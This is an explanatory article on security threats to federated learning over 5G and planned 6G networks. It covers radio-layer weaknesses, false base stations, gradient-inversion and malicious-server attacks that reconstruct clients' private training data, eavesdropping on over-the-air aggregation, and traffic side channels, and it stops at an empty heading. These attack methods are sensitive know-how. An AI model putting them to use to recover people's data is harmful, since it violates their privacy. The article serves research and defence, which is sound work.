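# Security threats to federated learning over beyond-5G wireless networks

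## How federated learning uses a radio network, and what existing wireless security covers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device, called a *client*, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central *server* only its *update*, which contains either the new model parameters or the changes to them. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends that model back out. This cycle is called a *round*, and training usually takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

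Researchers at Google introduced federated learning in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists applications that followed: next-word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android phones, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and models that groups of hospitals or banks train together without sharing their records. The method is attractive for privacy because what a person types or photographs does not have to leave the phone.

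Model updates have to leave the device, and many researchers have proposed sending them over mobile networks, first 5G and later "beyond-5G" systems, meaning further releases of the 5G standard and the planned sixth generation, 6G. Anyone within range of a radio link can listen to it or transmit over it, so an attacker who can disrupt a phone call or a download can, in principle, also interfere with a model's training.

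### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, set out the algorithm that most later work starts from, federated averaging. At round $t$ the server holds a global model with parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ makes several passes over its own $n_k$ training examples, adjusting the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error, and arrives at its own version $w_{t+1}^k$. The server collects these versions and takes a weighted average:

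$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients whose updates count in that round. A client with more examples gets more weight.

Losing a client's update can change the trained model even if nobody sends false data or breaks the encryption. For example, three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples might train a model with a single parameter and return the values 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0. The server's average, weighted by number of examples, is 3.1. If the third client's update never arrives, the server averages the other two and gets 1.75. In an ordinary download, the device requests a lost packet again, so the file ends up identical to the original.

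Phones make several local passes to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, and reasoned that computing on the phone added almost no burden by comparison. In their experiments, the extra local work cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks works only if the networks start training from the same point. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition models from different random starting points, and the averaged model performed badly. When the two models started from the same point, the average performed better than either one. Every client therefore needs the correct current global model before it begins training, so the algorithm depends on the downlink (base station to device) as much as on the uplink (device to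 base station).

### What a round looks like on the air

In each round of federated learning, a phone receives a burst of downlink traffic as the global model arrives, exchanges almost no traffic while it trains, then sends its update in a burst of uplink traffic. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) describes this pattern in order to study what an outsider could learn from it. The paper also points out that the size of the bursts and the length of the gap between them depend more on the model than on the network. An update takes about four bytes per parameter when parameters are stored as 32-bit numbers.

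At 4 bytes per parameter, a model with one million parameters gives an update of 4 MB, or 32 megabits, which takes 3.2 seconds to send over a 10 Mbit/s uplink. A phone sends an update every round it takes part in, so over 100 rounds it uploads 400 MB and downloads about as much. Ten phones sharing the same 10 Mbit/s uplink need 32 seconds per round to send their updates.

Large language models would be impractical under these conditions, but clients can train a small add-on (an adapter) and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *Federated Learning for LLMs over Mobile Networks* (Paolini, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) uses adapter updates of two sizes. The times below assume 10 Mbit/s, 32-bit parameters and no retransmissions.

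| Update | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| Small digit-recognition network, 199,210 parameters (McMahan and colleagues) | 0.8 MB | 0.6 s |
| One million parameters | 4 MB | 3.2 s |
| Language-model adapter (Paolini and colleagues) | 6.28 MB | 5.0 s |
| Image network, 1,663,370 parameters (McMahan and colleagues) | 6.7 MB | 5.3 s |
| Larger language-model adapter (Paolini and colleagues) | 42.7 MB | 34 s |

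The server closes each round at a deadline because it cannot wait indefinitely for updates. Paolini and colleagues point out that a late packet in an ordinary download is still useful, but an update that arrives after the deadline can no longer change the current model. The server either holds it for a later round or discards it. A longer deadline lets in more clients and more varied data, while a shorter one biases the model towards people with good reception. The network therefore affects whose data the model learns from, even when no attacker is present.

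The uplink is the weaker direction in 5G. *FedJam* (2025), which trains a jamming detector by federated learning, ran on a real testbed over both Wi-Fi and 5G. Uploads took substantially longer on 5G, mainly because the frame structure gave the uplink few time slots. Total latency was about the same on both networks because the model was small (12.52 MB of traffic per round), but the difference would be greater with a larger model.

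Al-Quraan, Mohjazi and colleagues (2021), in *Edge-Native Intelligence for 6G Communications Driven by Federated Learning*, distinguish two server arrangements. In the classical one, clients talk directly to one server. In the hierarchical one, servers at small base stations combine the updates of nearby clients and pass the result to a central server at a larger base station or in the cloud. Paolini and colleagues tested a version of the hierarchical arrangement in an emulated network. Four phones per round each sent a 42.7 MB update, and the base station forwarded only their sum, which cut the traffic behind the base station from about 171 MB to 42.7 MB per round.

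A base station that adds updates together needs them in a form it can add, so ordinary end-to-end encryption between phone and server can't be used.

### Pilots, channel state information and the control channel

Phone and base station exchange a good deal besides data, and several attacks on training go after this supporting traffic.

Radio waves bounce, fade and interfere with themselves on the way to the receiver. In the simplest description, the sender transmits $x$ and the receiver gets $y = hx$ plus some noise, where $h$ is whatever the channel did to the signal. The receiver does not know $h$. So the sender first transmits a *pilot signal* $p$ that both sides know in advance. The receiver gets roughly $hp$, divides by $p$, and has an estimate of $h$. It then uses that estimate to undo the distortion in the data that follows. The estimate is *channel state information*, or CSI. (With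 many antennas, $h$ becomes a table of numbers, one for each pair of sending and receiving antennas.)

The base station also needs CSI to set the data rate, transmit power and beam directions, and to decide when to serve each phone. The phone can measure the CSI and report it. Where uplink and downlink share a frequency, the base station can instead measure the phone's pilots and assume the channel is the same in both directions.

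If another transmitter sends a signal $a$ during the pilot, the receiver estimates the channel as $h + a/p$, and the same error affects everything it decodes until the next pilot. Digital traffic has error checks, so the usual result is failed packets and a slower link. Over-the-air computation, a proposed scheme in which clients transmit analogue signals simultaneously and the server receives only their sum, has no such checks.

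The *control channel* carries the base station's instructions about who transmits when. A 5G base station broadcasts a short message for every transmission it schedules. The message contains a temporary identifier for the phone, the part of the spectrum to use and the amount of data to expect. When a phone uploads a 4 MB update, the amounts in these messages add up to roughly 4 MB.

### What 5G protects and what it leaves open

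5G has considerably stronger security than earlier generations. *Security aspects*, from the mobile standards body 3GPP, lists the main features: the phone and network authenticate each other, and the system can encrypt user data and signalling, protect both against alteration, and hide the subscriber's identity. In 4G, a phone's first message to the core network was neither encrypted nor protected against tampering. 5G lets the phone protect the sensitive parts of that message, and NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, has demonstrated this feature in a working network.

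For a model update this means that, on a properly configured network, somebody with a radio receiver picks up only ciphertext. Three qualifications matter.

Operators can switch off some of 5G's security protections. The 5G security specification, 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), permits a "null" algorithm, which does nothing, for both encryption and integrity protection (the check that nobody altered the data on the way). According to 3GPP's *UP security mechanisms*, the core network sets a policy for each data session that determines whether either protection applies to user traffic. Phones must support integrity protection for signalling, but itecspec's *Security requirements and features*, a copy of another clause of the specification, lists its use for user data as optional and notes that it makes packets larger and takes processing power. *Applying 5G Cybersecurity and Privacy Capabilities*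 (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026), a NIST paper, notes that the standards leave the use of their security controls to whoever builds and deploys the network. Encryption without an integrity check hides a model update from a listener but does little to stop someone altering it. Most applications add another layer that does check integrity, such as the TLS encryption used for web traffic.

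The second qualification is that radio encryption covers only the link between the phone and the base station. Beyond the base station, an update's protection depends on the operator's own network security and any safeguards the application added.

The last one concerns everything that happens outside the encrypted session, and no configuration setting fixes it. A phone looking for a network first listens to broadcasts that describe each cell. The main one, called SIB1, goes out every 160 milliseconds. *A Lightweight Post-Quantum Authentication Framework for 5G Base Station Bootstrapping* (Darzi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the phone has to act on this broadcast before it shares any key with the network, and that the base station neither encrypts nor signs it. Adding a signature is hard because one SIB1 packet holds at most 372 bytes. On the paper's testbed, a standard quantum-resistant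 signature and its certificates took up 34 packets and delayed the phone by more than five seconds. The paper's own scheme fits into one packet and takes about 160 milliseconds, but it needs a key that the operator has already installed on the SIM.

After the broadcast, the phone asks for a connection and the base station grants it, also in plain text. Encryption starts only after authentication. Shuvo and colleagues stress that 5G never encrypts the scheduling messages on the control channel, so a passive receiver with no subscription can follow them for as long as the connection lasts.

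### The conventional threats

Wireless engineers agree on what can go wrong on a radio link, and they know how each problem affects a call or a download.

*Eavesdropping* on an unencrypted link lets the listener hear the call or read the file. Encryption hides the content, but the listener can still see when a phone is active and how much it sends. *Federated Learning for 6G Networks* (Sandeepa, Zeydan and colleagues, 2024) lists interception between device and server first among the privacy problems for federated learning.

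*Jamming* is transmitting interference so that a legitimate signal fails. A call drops or a download stalls, and service returns when the jamming stops. The survey *Challenges and Opportunities for Beyond-5G Wireless Security* (Ruzomberka et al., 2023) notes that 5G's control channel lacks robust error-correcting codes, so an attacker can disrupt it with very little power and remain hard to detect. Interfering with the synchronisation signals is also effective, because a phone whose timing is slightly off may get no data through.

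*Spoofing* is sending a signal that passes for a genuine one, such as a false pilot or synchronisation signal. The receiver works as designed but acts on false information, so the user sees a slow or dead connection and blames poor coverage.

A *false base station* spoofs a whole cell. It broadcasts its own unsigned system information, and nearby phones may try to join. Darzi and colleagues list the consequences as loss of service, tracking of a phone's location, a forced fall-back to weaker security, interception, and fake emergency alerts. Phones can also mishandle bad messages. *Semantics Over Syntax* (2026) tested commercial smartphones for crashes and failed connections by sending them altered but correctly formed set-up messages before integrity protection starts.

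Of the four, false base stations have the best record of use by criminals. A man drove around Singapore for up to 12 hours a day in October and November 2025 with a device that imitated a mobile network and sent more than 10,500 phishing messages to phones in range, according to AsiaOne's *'SMS blaster' in car sent over 10,500 phishing messages* (2026). Hungarian police detained a suspect over a similar device in a car. Telecompaper's *Hungarian authorities arrest SMS phishing fraudster* describes it as a fake "eNB" (a 4G base station) and reports that it disrupted the network of the operator Yettel. The operator's data show 88,235 network events linked to the device over ten days in July 2026, though Gondola's *Bűnözés a kibertérben* (2026) cautions that one phone can account for many events. Both men were after people's money or passwords, and neither case involved machine learning. The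 cases show only that the equipment exists, fits in a car and works on ordinary phones.

### What changes when the traffic is a model

The same four acts can have quite different results when the traffic is a round of training. Four questions help to sort them.

Attacks differ in the equipment, access and knowledge they require. A receiver within range is cheap and does not transmit. A transmitter is riskier to run and may need precise timing. Controlling a participating client or the server is a different kind of access that has little to do with radio. Some attacks also work only if the attacker knows what kind of model the clients are training, or can tell which phones belong to the training run.

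An attack may harm the privacy of the people whose data shaped an update, the model's accuracy, or its behaviour on a particular input that the attacker cares about. It may also just waste time, when rounds fail and the server has to repeat them. The model can also drift towards the clients whose updates got through, as in the one-parameter example above, a harm that has no counterpart in a phone call.

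Unlike a dropped call, which does not affect the next call, a corrupted update can affect later rounds of federated learning. Once it enters the average, it becomes part of the global model $w_{t+1}$, which every client uses as its starting point in the following round. Honest training in later rounds may or may not remove its effect, and this has to be measured. Information that has leaked, however, cannot be taken back.

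People notice a dropped call at once, but nobody is watching when a phone trains overnight on its charger. The server does see that an update is missing, but missing updates are normal. Daly and colleagues report that when Google trained one Japanese keyboard model with its older system, about 15 million phones received training work at least once. Of these, 6.5 million (43%) never finished any because they were interrupted, for example when the phone no longer met the conditions for taking part. If an attacker blocked a few hundred more phones, the attack would be very hard to distinguish from these ordinary failures.

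### The 2023 survey, and the features that widen exposure

Ruzomberka and colleagues devote two short paragraphs of their survey of beyond-5G security to federated learning. They credit it with keeping raw measurements off the network, but warn that an adversary may still recover sensitive information about users from the models that clients send, using inference attacks. They also warn that an adversary who injects malicious measurements may poison the models over the air, provided the adversary knows something about the model's structure. They conclude that securing distributed training requires research that combines adversarial machine learning, which has mostly looked at applications, with the study of threats on the radio link.

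The passage only outlines the two dangers and gives no experiment for either. It also leaves unclear whether false measurements would enter the data that clients train on or corrupt what they transmit. The condition about model structure looked like a real obstacle in 2023, but it looks weaker after *FLINT*, whose purpose was to infer the type of model from the unencrypted scheduling messages.

The rest of the survey explains why the problem should grow. Its argument is that each new radio technology adds control settings, and each setting depends on signals that an outsider can disturb. The main features are:

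- **More antennas.** Base stations with very large antenna arrays aim separate beams at many phones at once, which works only with accurate CSI.
- **Higher frequencies.** Bands above roughly 20 GHz need narrow beams, and sender and receiver have to keep them aligned by constant measurement.
- **Open interfaces.** The Open RAN movement publishes the connections between parts of a base station so that operators can mix suppliers. Operators see more of their own network, and so may attackers.
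- **Satellites, drones and high-altitude platforms.** The equipment moves fast, so channel estimates go stale quickly and errors in them cost more.
- **Models inside the network.** Planned systems use machine learning to estimate channels and allocate spectrum. A poisoned model could then degrade the network that carries its own updates.

### How much federated learning runs over cellular links today

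As far as the public record shows, federated learning has made very little use of cellular networks. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would take part only while charging and on an unmetered Wi-Fi connection, and Google kept that rule. Daly and colleagues count a phone as available when it is on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. By design, then, none of that training used cellular networks, except in homes whose Wi-Fi router itself connects through one.

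The older Google system did send rounds to phones. Its Japanese keyboard model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, about one every 18 minutes, with 6,500 phones in each. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, each a little over twice on average. An attacker parked outside one house would therefore have had almost nothing to attack. A factory or a fleet of vehicles with a dozen clients, each taking part every few rounds, is a far better target.

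Google has now moved this training off the phones. Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and the rounds run inside protected hardware on Google's servers, which will decrypt the data only for programs listed in a public log. Daly and colleagues report 17.8 million uploads in about six days for the same Japanese model. They still call this federated learning, using a 2024 definition that is based on privacy principles and does not require training on the device. It does not fit the older definition, in which devices send updates and keep their data. Because the rounds no longer use the radio link, an attacker there can target only the single encrypted upload over Wi-Fi.

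The argument for training over cellular networks is that it could include devices the Wi-Fi rule excludes. *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026) uses a trace of 1,000 real phones. Of these, 213 were charging and on Wi-Fi less than 5% of the time, and more than 600 met both conditions less than half the time. Cars, roadside sensors and farm equipment may never meet them. Existing work on such settings is mostly laboratory work. Shuvo and colleagues ran three clients on a 5G testbed built from open-source software, *FedJam* also used a testbed, and Paolini and colleagues obtained their results by emulation.

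Federated learning in 6G is further off. Sandeepa and colleagues wrote at the end of 2024 that 6G had no defined architecture and no real-world deployments to study. In June 2026, 3GPP set the timetable for Release 21, its first 6G standard (Chen, 2026, *3GPP sets 6G Release 21 timeline*). The specification is due in 2029, according to a Qualcomm post reported by ケータイ Watch (2026, *「6G」は2029年に仕様リリース、7GHz帯で400MHzの帯域幅も策定*). An industry panel expects 6G to build on 5G networks that already run without a 4G core (de Looper, 2026, *6G architecture starts with 5G standalone, panel says*). If it does, 6G will also have 5G's unsigned broadcasts and readable scheduling messages, unless the new specification fixes them.

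## Intercepting model updates

A model update is a list of numbers that a client computes from its private data. Under some conditions, an attacker who intercepts the update can work backwards to recover information about that data.

### From an update back to the data

During training, a client measures the model's error on its examples (the *loss*) and calculates the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. The list of these rates is the *gradient*. A client that takes one training step and reports the change in its parameters has in effect reported the gradient, scaled by the step size.

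For some models, an attacker can recover training data from an intercepted gradient by division. In these models, a neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. For a single training example, the gradient for each weight is the matching input times some factor, and the gradient for the bias is that factor alone. If the inputs are 0.2 and 0.7 and the factor is 0.5, the gradient contains 0.10, 0.35 and 0.5. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 0.2 and 0.7. When several examples activate the same neuron, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them.

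*Gradient inversion* means recovering training data from a gradient, by division or otherwise. Where division fails, the attacker can search. As Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, describe it, the attacker starts from random noise in place of the private input, computes the gradient that this dummy would have produced, and adjusts the dummy until its gradient resembles the observed one:

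$$\arg\min_{x,\,y}\; D\big(\nabla_w L(x^*, y^*),\ \nabla_w L(x, y)\big) + \lambda\,\omega(x)$$

Here $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the private inputs and labels, $x$ and $y$ are the attacker's dummies, $w$ is the model's parameters and $L$ is the loss. $D$ measures the distance between the two gradients. The term $\omega(x)$ penalises implausible inputs, such as images whose neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The attacker needs the model as well as the gradient, because the dummies' gradient depends on $w$.

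In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a record and tries only to determine whether the client trained on it. In the simplest version, the attacker computes the model's loss on the record and guesses "yes" if the loss is unusually low, since models tend to fit their training examples better than new ones. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance when everyone in the training data has the same illness. Guo and colleagues tested only gradient inversion, which they regard as the more powerful threat. Their results don't settle how exposed clients are to membership inference, because an attacker who cannot rebuild a record might still be able to tell whether the client trained on it.

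### How well reconstruction works

Guo and colleagues ran attacks on sets of 64 images, mostly with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They scored the results partly by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, a typical pixel is off by about 10% of the full brightness range.

Their searching attack became less accurate as the images or the batch (the number of examples averaged into one gradient) grew. They derived an upper bound on the error that grows with the square root of the product of batch size and number of pixels. Going from 32×32 pixels to 224×224 makes that bound seven times larger. The derivation assumes a search problem with a single lowest point, which is rare for neural networks, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

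Three other things got in the attacker's way:

- **The network.** Reconstruction from the deeper ResNet-50 was worse with a single image than from ResNet-18 with 64.
- **The stage of training.** A well-trained model produces similar gradients for different images, which makes them hard to tell apart. Early rounds therefore expose more than late ones.
- **Repeated labels.** With four images in the batch, all of different kinds, the attack reached 22 dB, a pixel error of about 8%. With four of the same kind it fell to 14 dB, or about 20%.

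Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker already knew the labels, which flatters the attack.

Ordinary federated averaging further protects the client, because several local training steps blur the individual gradients together. On small images, the best attack reached about 15 dB (a 17% pixel error), and the attacker had to know the client's training settings and simulate them. An attacker who treated the update as a single gradient never got above 11.6 dB. Guo and colleagues conclude that federated averaging itself offers resistance to this kind of attack.

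That conclusion rests on one fairly old search method. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer passive attacks that recover inputs exactly from batches of up to 200, provided the batch is smaller than the number of values in each input. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so images easily meet this condition, but tables with a few dozen columns usually do not.

Some attacks reconstruct training images from gradients using an image generator already trained on similar photographs. Guo and colleagues replaced the real gradient with random noise in one such attack, and it still produced plausible images as long as it had the right label. Since the generator and the label were enough to produce them, plausible images from this attack are weak evidence that the gradient leaked anything beyond the label.

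The small adapters that make language models practical over mobile links expose fewer numbers, but these may still be enough to reconstruct training data. Guo and colleagues attacked adapter updates for image models and reconstructed small images, including faces, relatively well, but large images poorly.

### An unencrypted update

If an operator leaves 5G's encryption off, an eavesdropper can sometimes read model updates sent over the air. How much the eavesdropper learns depends partly on whether the client sends its whole new model, as in federated averaging, or only the change from the global model it received.

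*On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) studies an eavesdropper who receives one client's uplink and tries to keep an accurate copy of that client's model. The paper defines protection as the expected squared distance between the client's model and the eavesdropper's copy, so a value of zero means the eavesdropper has an exact copy.

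Suppose the model has one parameter. The global value is 5.0, and the client trains it to 5.3. Some rounds later, other clients have moved the global value to 6.1, and the client trains it to 6.0. A listener who intercepts whole models sees 5.3 and then 6.0, while one who intercepts only the changes sees +0.3 and −0.1 and does not know the parameter's starting value or how far it moved between the two updates.

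For whole models, Maity and Chakrabarti prove that protection is zero however rarely interception succeeds, because one success is enough. For changes, some protection remains even if the listener catches every transmission. In the long run it amounts to

$$p(1-p)\sum_t \|r_t\|^2 \;+\; \Big\|e_0 + p\sum_t r_t\Big\|^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the server picks this client in a round, $e_0$ is the error in the listener's starting guess, and $r_t$ is the error in the listener's guess of how far the global model has moved from the client's last version. Client selection matters because $p$ appears in both terms. If the errors $r_t$ are taken as fixed, the first term is largest when the client takes part in half the rounds. The second depends on whether the listener's errors pile up or cancel. Maity and Chakrabarti point out that the server could choose $p$ to maximise the total.

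In a test, eight clients trained a small image classifier over 30 rounds. The client's own model reached 55–63% accuracy. An eavesdropper who intercepted half of the changes got a model with about 10–12% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Intercepting every change raised this to only about 13%.

All of this assumes that the listener cannot read the downlink. The server sends the global model to every selected client, and anyone who has it can add the intercepted change to recover the client's exact model. On an unencrypted link, a listener who can receive one direction may well receive the other, and any participating client already has the global model. Sending changes adds little overhead and is worth doing, but it does not replace encryption.

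Sending only the change also protects the model but not the data, because gradient inversion works from the change. In a second experiment, Maity and Chakrabarti compared plain changes with whole models to which the client had added noise for *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on what an output reveals about one person or record. Neither set of reconstructed images came close to the originals, but those from the changes had clearer outlines. Because only the whole models carried noise, the experiment can't show which format by itself leaks less data. Maity and Chakrabarti had to choose a very loose privacy limit ($\epsilon = 100$, where smaller is stricter) because anything stricter significantly reduced the client's accuracy.

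### An update under 5G encryption

An outsider who intercepts encrypted updates can't read them, but can still infer some things about the training from the timing and size of the transmission bursts. The server decrypts each update and can read it in full, unless the clients cryptographically mask their updates so that only the sum is readable.

The server is also a better-equipped attacker than any listener because it knows the exact global model and often the clients' training settings. A dishonest server can also choose the model that the clients train. Guo and colleagues tested an attack where the server adds a specially built layer at the front of the network. The attack recovered all 64 images when they arrived one at a time and 60 or 61 of them in a single batch of 64. The extra layer is easy to notice, and Guo and colleagues recommend that clients check the model they receive before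 training it.

Diana and colleagues alter only the model's parameters, not its architecture. Their server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron responds to records on one side of a boundary, and the boundaries are parallel. Subtracting the rescaled gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the contribution of the records between their boundaries. If there is one such record, the server can recover it by division. If there are several, it splits that region more finely in the next round.

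The attack introduces a test of whether a slice holds a single record. This matters for tables of numbers because people can often see that a reconstructed photograph is wrong but can't judge a row of income data by eye. Against a client holding 2,048 income records, the attack recovered every record in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. The best earlier method of this type needed 20 rounds, even with favourable information about the data. After four rounds, that earlier method had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, mixed with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not identify.

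These main results are for a fully connected network whose clients send one gradient computed on all their data and never inspect the model. A client that inspected it would find a thousand neurons with identical weights. An outside listener cannot run this attack because it requires replacing the model that the client trains, which integrity protection on the link prevents.

### An analogue sum

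Over-the-air computation (AirComp) gives up conventional encryption for speed, because ciphertexts normally can't be decrypted after they are added together in the air. Anyone in range can receive the result, but it is a sum of model updates.

An outsider's sum also differs from the server's. Let $u_k$ be one number from client $k$'s update and $h_k$ the effect of the channel between that client and the server. Each client divides by its own $h_k$ before transmitting, so that the signals line up on arrival. A listener elsewhere has different channels, $g_k$. Leaving out a common scaling factor, the two receive

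$$\text{server: } \sum_k u_k + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{listener: } \sum_k \frac{g_k}{h_k}\,u_k + \text{noise}$$

If two clients send 1 and 2, the server gets 3. A listener whose ratios $g_k/h_k$ happen to be 1 and −0.5 gets 0.

*Secure Over-the-Air Computation Against Multiple Eavesdroppers using Correlated Artificial Noise* (Nordlund, Maßny and colleagues, 2025) analysed how far this scrambling protects the sum. In simulations with ten clients, listeners who worked alone all did badly, and adding more hardly helped. When the listeners pooled their signals, their error fell sharply. If the receivers were noiseless, ten cooperating listeners could recover the individual values of all ten clients.

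An attacker can recover each client's signal with a single device if it has at least as many antennas as there are transmitting clients. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning With Joint Privacy-Accuracy Optimization* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each antenna as one equation and each client as one unknown, so the attacker can solve for every client's signal and then try gradient inversion on each. With fewer antennas, the attacker cannot cleanly separate the signals.

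How much an attacker can learn depends largely on what it knows about the channels. Feng and colleagues assume that it knows its own channel to every client, along with the scaling values that clients send to the server separately. Nordlund and colleagues prove that a listener with no knowledge of the signal phases can do no better, in squared error, than guess the average, even if nobody adds noise. Such a listener may still learn something, because one who learns a number's size but not its sign would still guess zero. Pilot signals make channels measurable, so relying on the listener's ignorance seems unsafe. An attacker who transmits false pilots can weaken the protection further.

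Adding clients helps. Zhu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Federated Learning Over the Air*, measured leakage by *mutual information*, the amount that seeing one quantity tells you about another. They bounded how much the received sum reveals about any one client's gradient in a round. For $N$ clients with similar data and no channel noise, the bound is

$$I_N \le \frac{C\,d^*}{N-1} + \frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1}$$

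where $C$ is a constant that depends on the gradients and $d^*$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which a gradient can vary. Leakage per client therefore falls about as fast as $1/N$, and channel noise lowers the bound further. When they trained a small network on handwritten letters and estimated the leakage directly, it fell in the same way as clients joined.

The bound can still be large even as it shrinks. With 100 clients and a $d^*$ of one million, the second term alone allows 7,250 bits per round, about 900 bytes. The actual leakage may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound also assumes a curious server that receives a single sum. An attacker with as many antennas as there are clients can separate their updates, so Zhu and colleagues' claim that AirComp limits eavesdroppers to the aggregate fails in that case. Adding clients makes this attack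 harder too, since separating 100 of them takes 100 antennas.

### Artificial noise and friendly jammers

Clients can hide the sum from an eavesdropper by adding random noise to what they send. If each client picks its noise independently, the noise also makes the server's estimate of the sum less accurate. Suppose the wanted signal arrives at the server with power 10 and the receiver's own noise has power 1. By Nordlund and colleagues' formula, the server's squared error is 1/11, or 9%, of the variance of the true sum. Artificial noise that arrives with power 10 raises this to 11/21, or 52%.

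Clients can share a secret random seed and shape their artificial noise so that it cancels at the server's location. In the simplest case, one client adds 5 and another subtracts 5. The noise does not cancel at a listener's location because the channels there are different. In simulations with ten clients and five listeners, this protected the sum of the updates almost as well as independent noise at full power, and the server's error was the same as with no artificial noise.

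The cancellation depends on accurate channel estimates. When Nordlund and colleagues introduced small errors into those estimates, the server's accuracy fell significantly while the listeners' hardly changed. Their optimised version also uses the listeners' channels, which a silent listener has no reason to reveal. They measured error in the received sum and did not train a model, so the effect on model accuracy is still unknown. The noise also gives no protection against the server itself, because it cancels there.

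Feng and colleagues add noise that reaches the server, and set its strength by weighing learning performance against leakage. In their simulations, their method leaked up to 80% less than the comparison schemes under strict privacy limits, with competitive learning performance. They define leakage as inversely proportional to the variance of the noise in the attacker's estimate, so an 80% cut means about five times the variance, not 80% fewer leaked images.

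In *friendly jamming*, separate devices transmit the noise. *Secure and Private Over-the-air Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues) describes a scheme in which some devices train while others transmit random signals. Devices near the eavesdropper make the best jammers, because their noise is strong there and weaker at the base station. The noise that does reach the base station also helps hide individual clients from the server. Clients with good radio channels need this protection most, because their signals stand out.

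Jamming the eavesdropper can make the model less accurate, because some of the jamming gets into the average and the jamming devices contribute no training. Yan and colleagues bound the second effect by $4(1 - K/N)^2 G^2$, where $K$ of the $N$ devices train and $G$ limits the size of a gradient. With 20 devices, the bound is $0.25\,G^2$ if 15 train and $G^2$ if only ten do. These are worst-case limits on the error in one round's average, and the finished model could lose less accuracy than they suggest. The scheme also assumes that the eavesdropper is a registered user of the network whose channel the base station knows perfectly. Yan and colleagues leave silent eavesdroppers, the more natural threat, for future work.

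### Many rounds, the same data

A client in federated learning trains on largely the same data each time the server picks it, so every update it sends is a new calculation on the same private records. The attack by Diana and colleagues depends on this repetition, because the server uses each round's updates to decide where to divide the data next. A passive eavesdropper can also combine updates from several rounds, but Diana and colleagues note that reconstructions by such methods still degrade sharply for batches of more than 256 large images.

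AirComp fails to hide a device's gradients when that device reports alone. Yan and colleagues describe a system that allows this when one device is much faster than the others. The sum then contains only that device's gradients, so an eavesdropper who keeps listening collects them round after round.

Training for more rounds also requires more noise in each round. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the privacy limit covers the whole training run, so for a fixed limit the noise variance in each round must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Each round of a 100-round run needs 100 times the noise variance of a single-round run, or ten times the amplitude.

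The number of related updates an eavesdropper can intercept from one device varies widely. The phones in Google's earlier keyboard training sent very few, but a factory machine that takes part in every third round would send more than 300 over a run of 1,000 rounds.

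## What encrypted radio traffic reveals about training

Encryption hides a message's content but hardly changes its length or when it is sent. Information that leaks through size, timing or pattern forms a *side channel*. In federated learning, the size of each upload and the quiet interval before it both depend on the model the phone is training.

### Why the pattern depends on the model

A listener can estimate a model's number of parameters by dividing the size of one upload by about four bytes. This would be enough to tell apart the two networks that McMahan and colleagues trained, because one network's update is more than eight times the size of the other's.

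During the quiet interval, the phone runs the model forward on its training examples to get predictions, then backward to get the gradient. The amount of computation depends on the model's size and its design, or *architecture*. A *convolutional neural network* (CNN), the usual design for images, applies the same few parameters at every position in a picture, so it does a lot of arithmetic per parameter. A *recurrent neural network* (RNN), used for sequences such as sensor readings, steps through its input one element at a time. A *Transformer*, the design behind large language models, relates every element of the input to every other. Three such models with a million parameters each would all produce 4 MB uploads, but their quiet intervals could differ in length.

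The interval also depends on the phone's speed and on how many examples it holds, so one interval reveals little. An attacker has to compare sizes, intervals and their regularity over several rounds.

### What an outsider can see

An observer at a Wi-Fi access point sees every encrypted packet, with its size, direction and time. An outsider on 5G does not see packets, but can read the base station's unencrypted scheduling messages, which specify how much data each phone may send or receive. The base station gives a phone a run of uplink permissions when it uploads, and almost none while it trains locally.

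According to *Breaking 5G on The Lower Layer* (2026), 4G and 5G leave many of the fast control procedures between phone and base station without encryption or integrity protection because encryption adds delay.

The remaining obstacle is that the base station scrambles each scheduling message with the phone's temporary identifier. *Robust and Precise Application Fingerprinting on 5G Physical Uplink Channel* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls these messages encrypted. *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?* (Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau, 2025) explains that scrambling is much weaker than encryption, because the identifier is only 16 bits long and, in the basic configuration, a listener can work it out from the message's own error check. Operators can choose a stricter setting in which a listener must already know the identifier to read the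 message.

Narrow beams also make eavesdropping harder, since a listener outside the beam may receive too weak a signal. Mansour Bahar and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of eavesdropping attacks and judged that ten had worked on 5G, all with specialised equipment or favourable conditions. They rated none as easy to reproduce.

### Recognising a model over Wi-Fi

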